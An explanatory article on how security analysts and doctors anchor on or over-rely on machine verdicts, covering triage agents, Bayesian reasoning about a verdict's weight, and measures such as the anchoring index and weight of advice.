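# Anchoring on machine-generated verdicts in security triage and other human decision tasks

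## What do analysts do with a machine's verdict, and what can go wrong?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks and handles alerts from its security software. Alerts arrive in large numbers and most are harmless, so analysts begin with triage, sorting alerts into those to close and those to investigate further. Traditionally, analysts have collected the evidence and then reached a conclusion. Increasingly, software examines the alert first, labels it malicious or benign, and shows the analyst the label, usually with a written rationale. This label is a machine verdict, and the analyst then decides whether to accept it.

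Like security analysts, doctors who read scans with diagnostic software may rely too heavily on an answer that is already on the screen, or stop looking once they have it. A long-standing remedy in medicine and intelligence analysis is to make people consider other explanations before they conclude. Whether this would help an analyst with a queue of alerts and a few minutes for each depends on exactly what goes wrong and what the analyst has to do.

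### One alert, from detection to closure

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a university SOC in enough detail to follow a single alert through it. Researchers worked there as entry-level analysts and then built an "agent", an assistant based on a large language model that can query the SOC's tools by itself.

The alert began when a detection rule matched web traffic from an outside address to one of the organisation's web servers and raised the warning "Possible SQL injection obfuscated via REVERSE function". In an SQL injection, an attacker hides database commands inside an ordinary-looking web request, hoping the site's database will run them. REVERSE, which spells text backwards, is one way to disguise such commands.

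Without the agent, a first-tier analyst (a student in this SOC) claims the ticket, reads the addresses, times and event type, looks up the outside address in reputation services, and writes up the findings. The analyst then closes the alert as a false alarm or escalates it to the second tier, whose analysts have more experience and more access to internal systems. With the agent, the analyst loads the ticket into a chat window, and the agent runs the lookups and returns a report with a verdict, the reasoning, the evidence and recommended actions.

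On this ticket, the agent classified the alert as malicious and recommended isolating the host and blocking the outside address. It based this on the rule match and some detections on VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus engines. The analyst told the agent to look at the traffic itself. The traffic was a request for a PNG image whose name happened to contain "Reverse(1)". Nothing in the request resembled a database command, and the pattern fitted an automated crawler. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

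This result is encouraging but limited evidence, because Banstola and colleagues tested only eight tickets and the analysts had built the tool themselves, so they had strong reason to read its output closely. It is also a little odd that the agent's published instructions tell it to inspect web payloads and avoid over-relying on VirusTotal; the paper does not state whether that line was added before or after the mistake. A busier analyst might not have asked, perhaps because each extra check uses up some of the time the agent saves. Manual triage took between 9 and 18 minutes a ticket, and the agent cut the average by about 40 per cent.

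The REVERSE alert was a *false positive*, an alarm about something harmless. A *false negative* is an attack that raises no alarm, or that a person or a machine dismisses. The terms can be confusing because both apply at every stage of triage. Here the detection rule produced one false positive and the agent's first verdict was another. Commercial tools also use "False Positive" as the label for an alert they classify as harmless. If the request had really carried an injection, an agent that applied that label would have produced a false negative.

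How often each error can occur depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are malicious. Microsoft says that in most organisations, more than 90 per cent of the emails employees report as suspicious are false positives. This is a vendor's figure for one kind of alert, but if it is right, fewer than 100 of every 1,000 reports are real attacks. An analyst who closed all 1,000 without opening them would be right more than 90 per cent of the time but would miss every attack.

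### Anchoring and its neighbours

Anchoring is the tendency of a value or conclusion seen early to pull a later judgement towards it. In the classic demonstration, described by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who had seen 10 and 45 per cent among people who had seen 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A few later studies that drew the number by an openly random method, such as a die roll, did not find the effect. Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring occurs.

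The wheel's number carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is a mistake. But a verdict from a reasonably good triage agent is evidence about the alert, and an analyst would be wrong to ignore it. Anchoring on a verdict is therefore a fault only when the verdict influences the analyst more than its accuracy justifies, which is much harder to demonstrate than movement towards an uninformative number.

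Anchoring is also easy to mistake for other things. Suppose the REVERSE ticket is showing the wrong verdict, "malicious", and an observer has a recording of everything the analyst opens, types and clicks.

Anchoring would probably not be visible in that recording. The analyst might read the traffic log with some care and put the chance of an attack at 60 per cent. Only a comparison with similar analysts who saw the same log but no verdict would show the anchoring. If they put the chance at 20 per cent, the verdict has shifted the first analyst's estimate.

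The recording is more useful for *automation bias*, which means following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine raises no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. The observer would see the analyst isolate the host because the report recommends it, even though the log is open on the screen and the harmless filename is visible. Failing to act needs a different example, in which a log contains a real injection that no rule matches. The analyst has the log open for some other reason but does nothing because no alert has come up.

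An analyst with *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes, can look thorough. The recording would show one search after another: the outside address's reputation, earlier alerts about it, complaints from other organisations. These searches could support "malicious" but not refute it. If the analyst did reach the traffic log, they would read the crawler's requests as an attacker's probing. The analyst's own first hunch could have the same effect without a machine's verdict.

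*Premature closure* is accepting a conclusion and ending the search before examining the evidence that could overturn it. To detect it, the observer would note when the analyst stopped and what they had not opened. The decisive item on this ticket is the request, so an analyst who reads the report, glances at VirusTotal and records "malicious" without opening the request has stopped too soon, even if the verdict had been right.

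An analyst could commit all four faults on one ticket, and the ticketing system would show "malicious, host isolated" for any of them. It would show the same entry if the analyst had accepted a correct verdict for good reasons. Researchers who have only the final decisions therefore tend to use two broader terms that describe the outcome but not its cause: *over-reliance*, following a machine when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, rejecting it when it is right.

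A wrong "benign" verdict is also less likely to be caught than a wrong "malicious" one. When a first-tier analyst accepts a wrong "malicious" verdict and escalates the ticket, a second-tier analyst with better access reviews the case. If the analyst instead accepts a wrong "benign" verdict, the ticket closes, and nobody has a reason to reopen it in the ordinary workflow.

### Three things called "requiring alternatives"

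A requirement to consider alternatives means that a person must name or assess at least one other explanation before recording a conclusion. People also use the phrase more loosely, for procedures that require quite different things of the analyst.

Under the strict rule, *the person names other explanations*. Before recording "malicious" on the REVERSE ticket, the analyst would have to write down something other than an attack that could have triggered the detection rule. The useful entry would have been "a harmless file with that word in its name", because it identifies the evidence to check. But an analyst in a hurry could type "misconfiguration" on every ticket. The strict rule is similar to the *consider-the-opposite* instruction in psychology, which asks people to think of reasons why their first answer, or the anchor, may be wrong.

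In a second procedure, *the person judges the case before seeing the verdict*. The analyst reads the traffic, enters "benign" or "malicious", and only then opens the agent's report, so the verdict cannot anchor that first judgement. However, the procedure doesn't require anyone to think of another explanation, and the analyst may become attached to the initial answer. Much of the time saving also disappears because the analyst has to gather the evidence.

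The machine could also *display other explanations*. The report on the REVERSE ticket would list "SQL injection" beside "automated crawler requesting an image", with the evidence for each. This requires the least effort from the analyst, who may not read past the top line. It also leaves the choice of alternatives to the same software whose verdict is in doubt. If the true explanation is missing, the list could make the analyst more confident than the verdict alone would.

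Naming alternatives and judging before seeing the machine's verdict are both forms of *cognitive forcing*, meaning any step in a procedure or interface that makes a person think before accepting an answer. A displayed list of alternatives counts only if the analyst has to do something with it. The evidence for each form differs in strength and in what it shows, so a good result for judging first does not justify adding a compulsory text box.

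### Triage agents in 2026: advising and closing

All three versions assume that a person makes the decision. In 2026 that depends on how the SOC has set up its software.

In its basic form, Google's triage agent advises the analyst. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, an investigation starts by default five minutes after the alert, so that late-arriving events can come in, and takes about 60 seconds on average. The analyst gets a true-positive or false-positive verdict, a confidence level, a written explanation and suggestions for further investigation, and can also inspect the steps the agent took.

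A few settings can make the same advisory tool close alerts automatically. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how a customer can connect the verdict to a playbook, a scripted sequence of responses. In its worked example, the playbook responds to true positives with actions such as isolating a host, and it automatically closes alerts judged false positives with high confidence. An analyst checks only the false positives with low or medium confidence. A confident but wrong "benign" verdict is the error a SOC should fear most, and under this arrangement nobody sees it at triage.

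Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent divides work with analysts according to its verdict. It resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves incidents open for an analyst when it classifies the alert as a true positive. It explains each classification in writing, and analysts can change the classification later. The agent extends the phishing agent that Bono (2025) tested on analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. As of May 2026, it was generally available for emails that users report and in preview for some cloud and identity alerts. An analyst who reviews only the open incidents will see the agent's false alarms but not any attacks it mistakenly resolved as false positives.

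Some products let users set how much the machine can do without approval. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) reports on AlertZero, a set of agents that the security company Elastic released as a technical preview in November. In Manual mode, an analyst must approve each proposed action, such as closing a false positive. An intermediate mode lets the agents investigate gaps in detection on their own but still requires approval for changes. In Supervised mode, the agents carry out selected actions without prior approval and analysts review the results afterwards. When an analyst approves an action, the system records it as the analyst's own decision, so anyone who later studies over-reliance cannot tell from the log whether the analyst considered the action or approved it by reflex.

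The share of SOCs that work in each of these ways is uncertain. SANS (2026), a security training institute, surveyed 444 practitioners and found that 79 per cent of SOCs use some form of AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent have made it part of a defined workflow. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that the other 43 per cent use it outside any such workflow, often on an individual analyst's initiative. Crowley warns of analysts who produce results they cannot validate, but the survey did not measure how often analysts accept a wrong result.

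Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a start-up with an interest in the answer. Thirty per cent said they let agents act with high or full autonomy, 23 per cent let agents act within set boundaries, and 47 per cent have people carry out actions or approve them in advance. If these figures are roughly right, having an analyst between the verdict and the action is still the most common arrangement, but fewer than half use it.

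Accuracy is even harder to establish from outside. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) state in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that Google's agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. TechInformed pointed out that the announcement gives no false-positive rates. In a separate SANS survey of 536 IT and security professionals, summarised in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, including confident output that turned out to be wrong.

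When the software closes alerts itself, no analyst takes part in the decision, so a requirement to consider alternatives could apply only to a later review. The reviewer would start from a closed ticket with the machine's verdict and reasons already attached.

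## When is following the verdict a mistake?

An analyst who suspects an attack but changes their mind after reading the machine's "benign" verdict may be reasoning well, because a verdict, unlike a number on a wheel of fortune, is usually evidence. Before calling the analyst anchored, an observer needs to know how much the verdict *should* have changed their judgment.

### What a verdict is worth

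Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 19 that an alert is malicious mean one attack for every 19 harmless alerts, which is a probability of 1 in 20, or 5 per cent. The rule multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the alert is malicious than if it is benign:

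odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio above 1 is evidence for an attack, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against one. A number known to be random has a ratio of exactly 1, so it is not evidence either way.

Suppose that 95 per cent of the alerts a SOC's triage agent labels "benign" are harmless. The odds that such an alert is malicious are then 1 to 19. An analyst opens a log that the agent didn't read and finds that the server contacted an unfamiliar address just after the suspicious request. If such contact is five times as common in attacks as in harmless alerts, the odds rise to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21 per cent.

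The analyst should not close the alert, even though "benign" is still much more likely to be correct. A missed attack usually causes a greater loss than a needless escalation. Suppose the loss is ten times as great. If the probability of an attack is p, closing the alert has an expected loss of 10 × p, and escalating it has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and above that escalating has the lower expected loss. Among 1,000 alerts like this one, about 208 would be attacks, so closing them all would lose 2,080 units and escalating them all would lose 792.

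Without the log entry, the probability would have stayed at 5 per cent and the analyst would have been right to close. Following the verdict became a mistake only once the analyst found evidence that outweighed it.

If the analyst instead believes that "benign" labels are right 99 per cent of the time, the starting odds of an attack are 1 to 99. The log entry raises them to 5 to 99, a probability of just under 5 per cent, so the analyst closes the alert, having read the log and judged its importance correctly. With this evidence and these costs, the decision changes to closing the alert once the analyst's estimate of the label's reliability passes about 98 per cent. Few people could tell from experience whether an agent's labels are that reliable, because the difference is a handful of missed attacks per hundred closed tickets, and in many SOCs nobody reopens closed tickets.

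An analyst who doesn't overrate the agent can still reach the same wrong answer by counting evidence twice. Suppose the agent's report gives the outside address's clean reputation as a reason for its verdict, and the analyst then looks up the address and finds the same clean record. The analyst has learned almost nothing new, because the agent had already used that record. If clean records are five times as common among harmless alerts, counting the record again would wrongly cut the odds from 1 to 19 down to 1 to 95.

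| What the analyst assumes | Odds of malicious before the log entry | Odds after it | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Benign" labels are right 95% of the time | 1 to 19 | 5 to 19 | 21% | Escalate |
| "Benign" labels are right 99% of the time | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | 5% | Close |
| Labels are right 95% of the time, and the clean reputation counts again | 1 to 95 | 5 to 95 | 5% | Close |

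An analyst can also double count against the verdict, by treating a bad reputation as fresh evidence when the agent has already allowed for it. The weight of a finding depends on how much more common it is among attacks the agent labelled "benign" than among harmless alerts with the same label. That ratio is usually closer to 1 when the agent has already weighed the finding properly. On the REVERSE ticket, the agent had already used the VirusTotal detections in its first verdict, so looking at them again would have added little, whereas the web request was new evidence and settled the case.

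A figure like "95 per cent right" also depends on the base rate. If 10 per cent of all alerts in the invented SOC are malicious, the odds of an attack are 1 to 9 before anyone looks, and a tool that labelled every alert "benign" would be right 90 per cent of the time. The agent's "benign" label moves the odds to 1 to 19. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.47, so the label roughly halves the odds of an attack, which is much weaker evidence than "95 per cent" suggests. The 95 per cent already includes the base rate, so an analyst who applies the base rate again counts it twice.

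### Told 85 per cent, given 60

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayes' rule to define anchoring exactly. In its model, a person's final odds are the product of three ratios, for the base rate, the evidence in the case and the machine's output, each raised to a power. For a rational person, every power is 1. An anchored person puts a power above 1 on the machine's output, giving it too much weight. In the invented SOC with a 10 per cent base rate, treating a 95 per cent label as a 99 per cent label amounts to a power of about 3.2. The model assumes that the case evidence and the machine's output are independent given the true answer, and double counting breaks that assumption.

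The experiments did not estimate that power directly. They measured how often people agreed with the machine, especially when it was wrong and the person knew enough to see that.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 47 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw facts such as weekly study hours, absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, and after each guess they learned the right answer and the machine's prediction. The researchers told them the machine was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. Its real accuracy was 70.8 per cent on the data used to build it and 66.5 per cent on new cases. The researchers reversed eight correct predictions in the 36 test cases, so the predictions participants saw were right only 58.3 per cent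 of the time.

Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, in randomly ordered blocks. On the eight reversed predictions, they rejected the machine's answer 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. On the other cases, they rejected it only about a tenth of the time, whatever the time limit. Rastogi and colleagues concluded that anchoring comes partly from having too little time to move away from the machine's answer.

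The second experiment had 479 participants and a weaker machine. The researchers showed participants three useful facts about each student that they withheld from the machine. The machine was right about 60 per cent of the time, but the researchers again told participants the figure was 85. One group worked without the machine. The other four saw its prediction and differed in how much time they had for each case. In two of these four, participants got 25 seconds when the machine's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of the two also saw the confidence level.

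When the machine was wrong and its confidence was low, people working alone were right 61.8 per cent of the time. Those who saw its prediction were right between 36.2 and 43.8 per cent of the time, and the group that also saw the confidence level did best among them. People working alone had more time on average, but one assisted group had the same 25 seconds on these cases and scored 37.5 per cent, so time doesn't explain the gap. Over all the cases, the four assisted groups scored between 61.0 and 61.9 per cent, about the same as the 61.9 per cent for people working alone.

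The wrong predictions pulled people towards wrong answers, but Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, argues that this is not necessarily a bias. Participants had heard that the machine was 85 per cent accurate, and 15 practice cases had confirmed it, so trusting it was reasonable given what they knew. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for believing information that was designed to deceive them.

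The false figure could lead a participant to follow a wrong prediction even if they weighed the evidence perfectly. Suppose the machine predicts "pass", but the participant's own reading of the record favours "fail" by 3 to 1. If the machine is right 85 per cent of the time, its prediction favours "pass" by about 5.7 to 1. The combined odds are then 1.9 to 1 for "pass", and the participant would follow the prediction. If the machine is right only 60 per cent of the time, its prediction favours "pass" by 1.5 to 1. The combined odds are then 2 to 1 for "fail", and the participant would reject the prediction.

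Collins also points out that when the machine's predictions were right, people who saw them did much better than people working alone. Across the groups, whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. Collins notes that in the first experiment, the researchers did not preregister their analysis and the effect of time only just reached statistical significance. Disagreement with the machine is also an ambiguous measure, because it can't distinguish a person who starts from the machine's answer and adjusts too little from one who defers to the machine unless there is a clear reason not to.

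This is a strong objection to the word "bias", but it doesn't show that the participants weighed the predictions correctly. They might have given the machine more weight than even 85 per cent accuracy would justify. The experiments can't show whether the participants did, because the strength of each participant's own evidence wasn't measured.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues that used a similar setup. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The gap between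 the groups could arise because experts resist anchoring better, or because they see more in the image, in which case they should give the suggestion less weight.

A vendor's accuracy figure may come from other organisations' alerts, and the agent may do worse on a SOC's own. If it does, an analyst who trusts the figure will make mistakes, much as Rastogi's participants did, and the remedy is to measure the agent on local alerts. Asking the analyst to think of other explanations would help only if it led them to evidence strong enough to outweigh the false figure.

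### Doctors given flawed advice

The same dispute has arisen over a medical trial. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and checking their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

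Doctors who received unaltered advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three flawed cases was about twice the average difference.

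Qazi and colleagues interpret the result as automation bias that persists after training. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that it is the ordinary effect of wrong information. People also do worse when a usually reliable colleague gives them bad advice, and we would not attribute that to a particular bias toward colleagues.

The trial's design is consistent with this reply. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, shows that both groups received advice from ChatGPT and no group worked without it. The 14 points therefore combine the harm done by bad advice with the help given by good advice, and the trial can't show how much of the gap was harm. If doctors working alone would have scored about 79 per cent, for instance, good advice raised the score by six points and bad advice lowered it by six.

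The original interpretation also has some merit. Accepting wrong advice counts as automation bias if the doctor had evidence against it, and these doctors had the written case, ordinary reference sources and their training in checking a model's output. If these were enough to expose the planted errors, doctors who accepted the errors gave the advice too much weight. But the trial did not establish this. A group working without advice would have shown how often doctors reached the right diagnosis from the written case alone.

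For every case, the scored answer form asked doctors for their three leading diagnoses and the findings that supported and opposed each one. This is close to the remedy of requiring people to consider alternatives, yet flawed advice still lowered the scores. All the doctors filled in the same form, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done even worse without it. It does suggest that listing alternatives doesn't fully protect against flawed advice, particularly when doctors can fill in the list from the machine's advice. The same group has since tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

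Misleading evidence can have this effect without any machine. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, comments on an experiment in which a distracting symptom drew medical students towards a wrong diagnosis, a pattern the experimenters linked to premature closure. Norman argues that, to a student who doesn't know the answer, the symptom is just another clinical finding, and it does make the wrong diagnosis more probable. A computer that applied Bayes' rule to the same case would also shift towards the wrong diagnosis, and no one would say it had stopped thinking too early. Norman reports checking this by having an AI model work through one of the cases as a Bayesian would.

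Norman concedes one exception, which is that the students did somewhat worse when the distracting symptom came early. Norman considers this effect small, but a rational response to the evidence cannot explain it, because the order of the evidence makes no difference in Bayes' rule. Multiplying by 5 and then by 1/3 gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order. The same test would work in a SOC. Analysts who see a verdict before the log should end up, on average, with the same probability as analysts who see it afterwards. If the first group ends up closer to the verdict, the verdict's position on the screen has influenced them in a way that its content does not justify.

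Norman adds that reviewers looking back over diagnostic work do not agree on which biases it shows. If a trained reviewer can't reliably recognise premature closure in a case record, a SOC manager reading old tickets probably can't either.

### Giving the verdict too little weight

Collins thinks the usual problem is that people move too far from good advice, which is the opposite of anchoring. He reanalysed data from a 2018 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people could adjust an algorithm's forecasts. The adjustments made no difference to accuracy in one group that chose to use the algorithm, and made the forecasts worse in another.

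The largest synthesis on the subject, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined 370 results from 106 studies. In most of them, people working with a machine did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. On creative tasks, the pair more often did better than either alone. Security triage is a decision task, so on this evidence a SOC should not assume that an analyst working with an agent will be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

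Newer medical evidence mostly agrees. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. It gives distrust as one likely reason, since people often override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so most. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors assisted by a language model did not reliably beat the model alone. It also cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which assisted doctors outperformed unassisted ones on several measures, although the size of the benefit varied and the risk of biased results was substantial.

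In the first of those three trials, from 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76 per cent for doctors with access to a language model and 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the second group. The doctors with access to the model made little use of its better answers, so a measure designed to reduce anchoring might have left them worse off.

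A more recent experiment shows both mistakes in the same people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from an AI system called CORA with the texts it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

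Doctors switched to CORA's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They were far from deferring blindly, but judging by the counts, CORA alone was right in about 87.5 per cent of the same decisions. Doctors would have scored about five points higher if they had accepted all its answers.

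The doctors seem to have decided largely by whether the cited texts appeared to support CORA's answer. That is a sensible rule, because CORA was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most doctors saw such support and on 65.8 per cent of the others. But when CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw support in a citation, compared with 2 of the 25 where they did not. These numbers are small, and the doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so being persuaded by the answer may have made the citations look better. A triage agent's written rationale could mislead an analyst in the same way.

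These comparisons count every error equally, but a SOC would not. An agent that is more accurate than the analyst could still be worse to follow if its mistakes are mostly missed attacks. If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, an analyst who escalates nine harmless alerts to catch one attack reduces the total harm, even though their accuracy score falls.

### A criterion for triage

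Anchoring on a verdict is an error when an analyst gives it more weight than its reliability and the remaining evidence justify. To judge this, a SOC needs to know how often similar verdicts have been right on its own alerts. It can estimate this by having someone investigate a random sample of closed tickets from scratch. It also needs to know which evidence the agent used, so the analyst can tell whether a finding is new or already reflected in the verdict.

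Under this criterion, a single outcome says little about whether an analyst made a mistake. In the invented SOC, an analyst who closes "benign" alerts when there is no evidence against the label will miss an attack one time in 20 despite judging correctly. Closing the alert with the suspicious log entry is a mistake, even though such alerts are harmless about four times in five.

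## How are anchoring and premature closure measured?

Measuring anchoring always requires a comparison, because a closed ticket doesn't record what the analyst would have decided without the verdict. Researchers compare people who saw different verdicts, people who saw a verdict with people who saw none, or one person's answers before and after seeing a verdict. These comparisons measure different things, though researchers often describe the results in the same words. Premature closure is harder to measure, because it concerns evidence the person never properly examined.

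### How far an estimate moves

The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995, compares two groups that see different anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the groups' estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 0.36.

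Suppose two groups of analysts judge the same alert. One group's report puts the chance of an attack at 90 per cent and the other's puts it at 10. If the groups' median estimates are 62 and 30 per cent, the anchoring index is 32 ÷ 80, or 0.4. The index doesn't show which report had more influence, so Jacowitz and Kahneman also asked a calibration group to estimate without an anchor, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. If analysts who saw no report had a median of 35 per cent, the high figure moved the median 27 of a possible 55 points, and the low figure moved it 5 of a possible 25.

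When the anchor comes from a triage agent, an index of 0.4 could be too high, too low or about right. A large shift in an estimate may also leave the decision unchanged. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large anchoring effects on doctors' estimates but no difference in the treatments they chose. In the invented SOC, where analysts should escalate anything above about 9 per cent, estimates of 30 and 62 per cent both lead to escalation.

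The index describes groups. To score one person, researchers ask for an estimate before and after the advice and calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

An analyst who starts at 60 per cent, reads a report with an estimate of 10 per cent and settles on 35 per cent has a weight of −25 ÷ −50, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the report, and 1 means the analyst adopted its figure.

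*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses essentially the same fraction to score anchoring on general-knowledge questions. Psychologists who study anchoring treat anything above 0 as bias, while those who study advice typically find a mean weight of about 0.3 and worry that it is too low. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, one explanation for such low weights is that people anchor on their own first estimate. Anchoring can therefore raise or lower the weight, depending on whether people anchor on the machine's estimate or their own.

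The right weight to give an agent's estimate varies from case to case. Suppose attacks and harmless alerts are equally common in a test. An analyst whose evidence is evenly balanced puts the chance of an attack at 50 per cent, and an agent with entirely separate evidence puts it at 10 per cent. Bayes' rule combines these into 10 per cent, so the analyst should adopt the agent's figure, which means giving it a weight of 1. If the agent had seen only the same evidence as the analyst, the right weight could be much lower.

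Averages can also mislead. If seven analysts in ten ignore the report and three adopt its figure, the mean weight is 0.3, the same as if all ten had moved three-tenths of the way toward that figure. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes this warning to Soll and Larrick. This matters to a SOC because three analysts who copy every verdict will miss different attacks than ten who are slightly swayed.

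The formula also gives extreme or undefined values when the person's first estimate is close to the machine's. An analyst who starts at 12 per cent, sees the machine's estimate of 10 and ends at 7 has a weight of 2.5. If the analyst starts at 10, the weight is undefined because the divisor is zero. Researchers often trim or discard values outside the range from 0 to 1. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, this removed 12.57 per cent of the observations.

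### Twenty-eight pathologists, before and after

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used before-and-after measurement with 28 trained pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. This percentage matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

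Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimates. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others. With the estimates, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points on images without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 on images with it.

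Rosbach and colleagues used a modified weight of advice that keeps every value between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the expert's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. The mean was 0.51 over all the images, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect that time pressure makes stronger. But they cite *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* for the view that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is independent and well meant. By that standard, 0.51 isn't evidence of a fault. The increase under time pressure could be partly sensible too, since the experts' unaided estimates were worse when they had to hurry.

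The modified formula also ignores the direction in which an estimate moves. Suppose an expert first says 40 per cent, the AI says 60, and the expert then says 30. The ordinary weight is −0.5, because the expert moved away from the advice, but the modified weight is 0.25. Few people would give exactly the same estimate after two weeks, and this formula counts any change as reliance on the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the formula loses the direction, so they also fitted a regression that preserves it. In that model of the final estimate, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The 0.44 probably still overstates the AI's influence. When a first estimate is far off partly by chance, a second estimate tends to be closer to the truth. The AI's figure was often close to the truth too, so some experts would have moved towards it without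 seeing it. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it couldn't measure how much they would have moved.

The researchers also counted harmful reversals. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one kind of DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer, and in 29 an expert who had been wrong followed it to a right one. Harmful reversals therefore slightly outnumbered helpful ones, even though the average error fell.

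Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 reversals by all 560 judgements and report an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. In many of those judgements, no harmful reversal was possible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If, for example, only 150 judgements allowed a harmful reversal, the rate would be 25 per cent. Readers comparing published rates of automation bias therefore need to check the denominator of each.

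### Seeded errors and a group without verdicts

Triage agents often give a label without a numerical estimate, so a SOC may have to count wrong decisions. Researchers can place seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong verdicts, among ordinary cases and give the same cases to a second group with no verdicts:

excess errors = error rate with a wrong verdict − error rate on the same cases with no verdict

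Suppose that 45 per cent of analysts close an alert about a real attack when the agent wrongly labels it "benign", and 25 per cent of a second group close it when they see no label. The label accounts for 20 percentage points, and the other 25 reflect the difficulty of the case. Without the second group, a manager could blame the agent for all 45. Rastogi's second experiment had a comparison group like this, but the trial of flawed ChatGPT advice did not.

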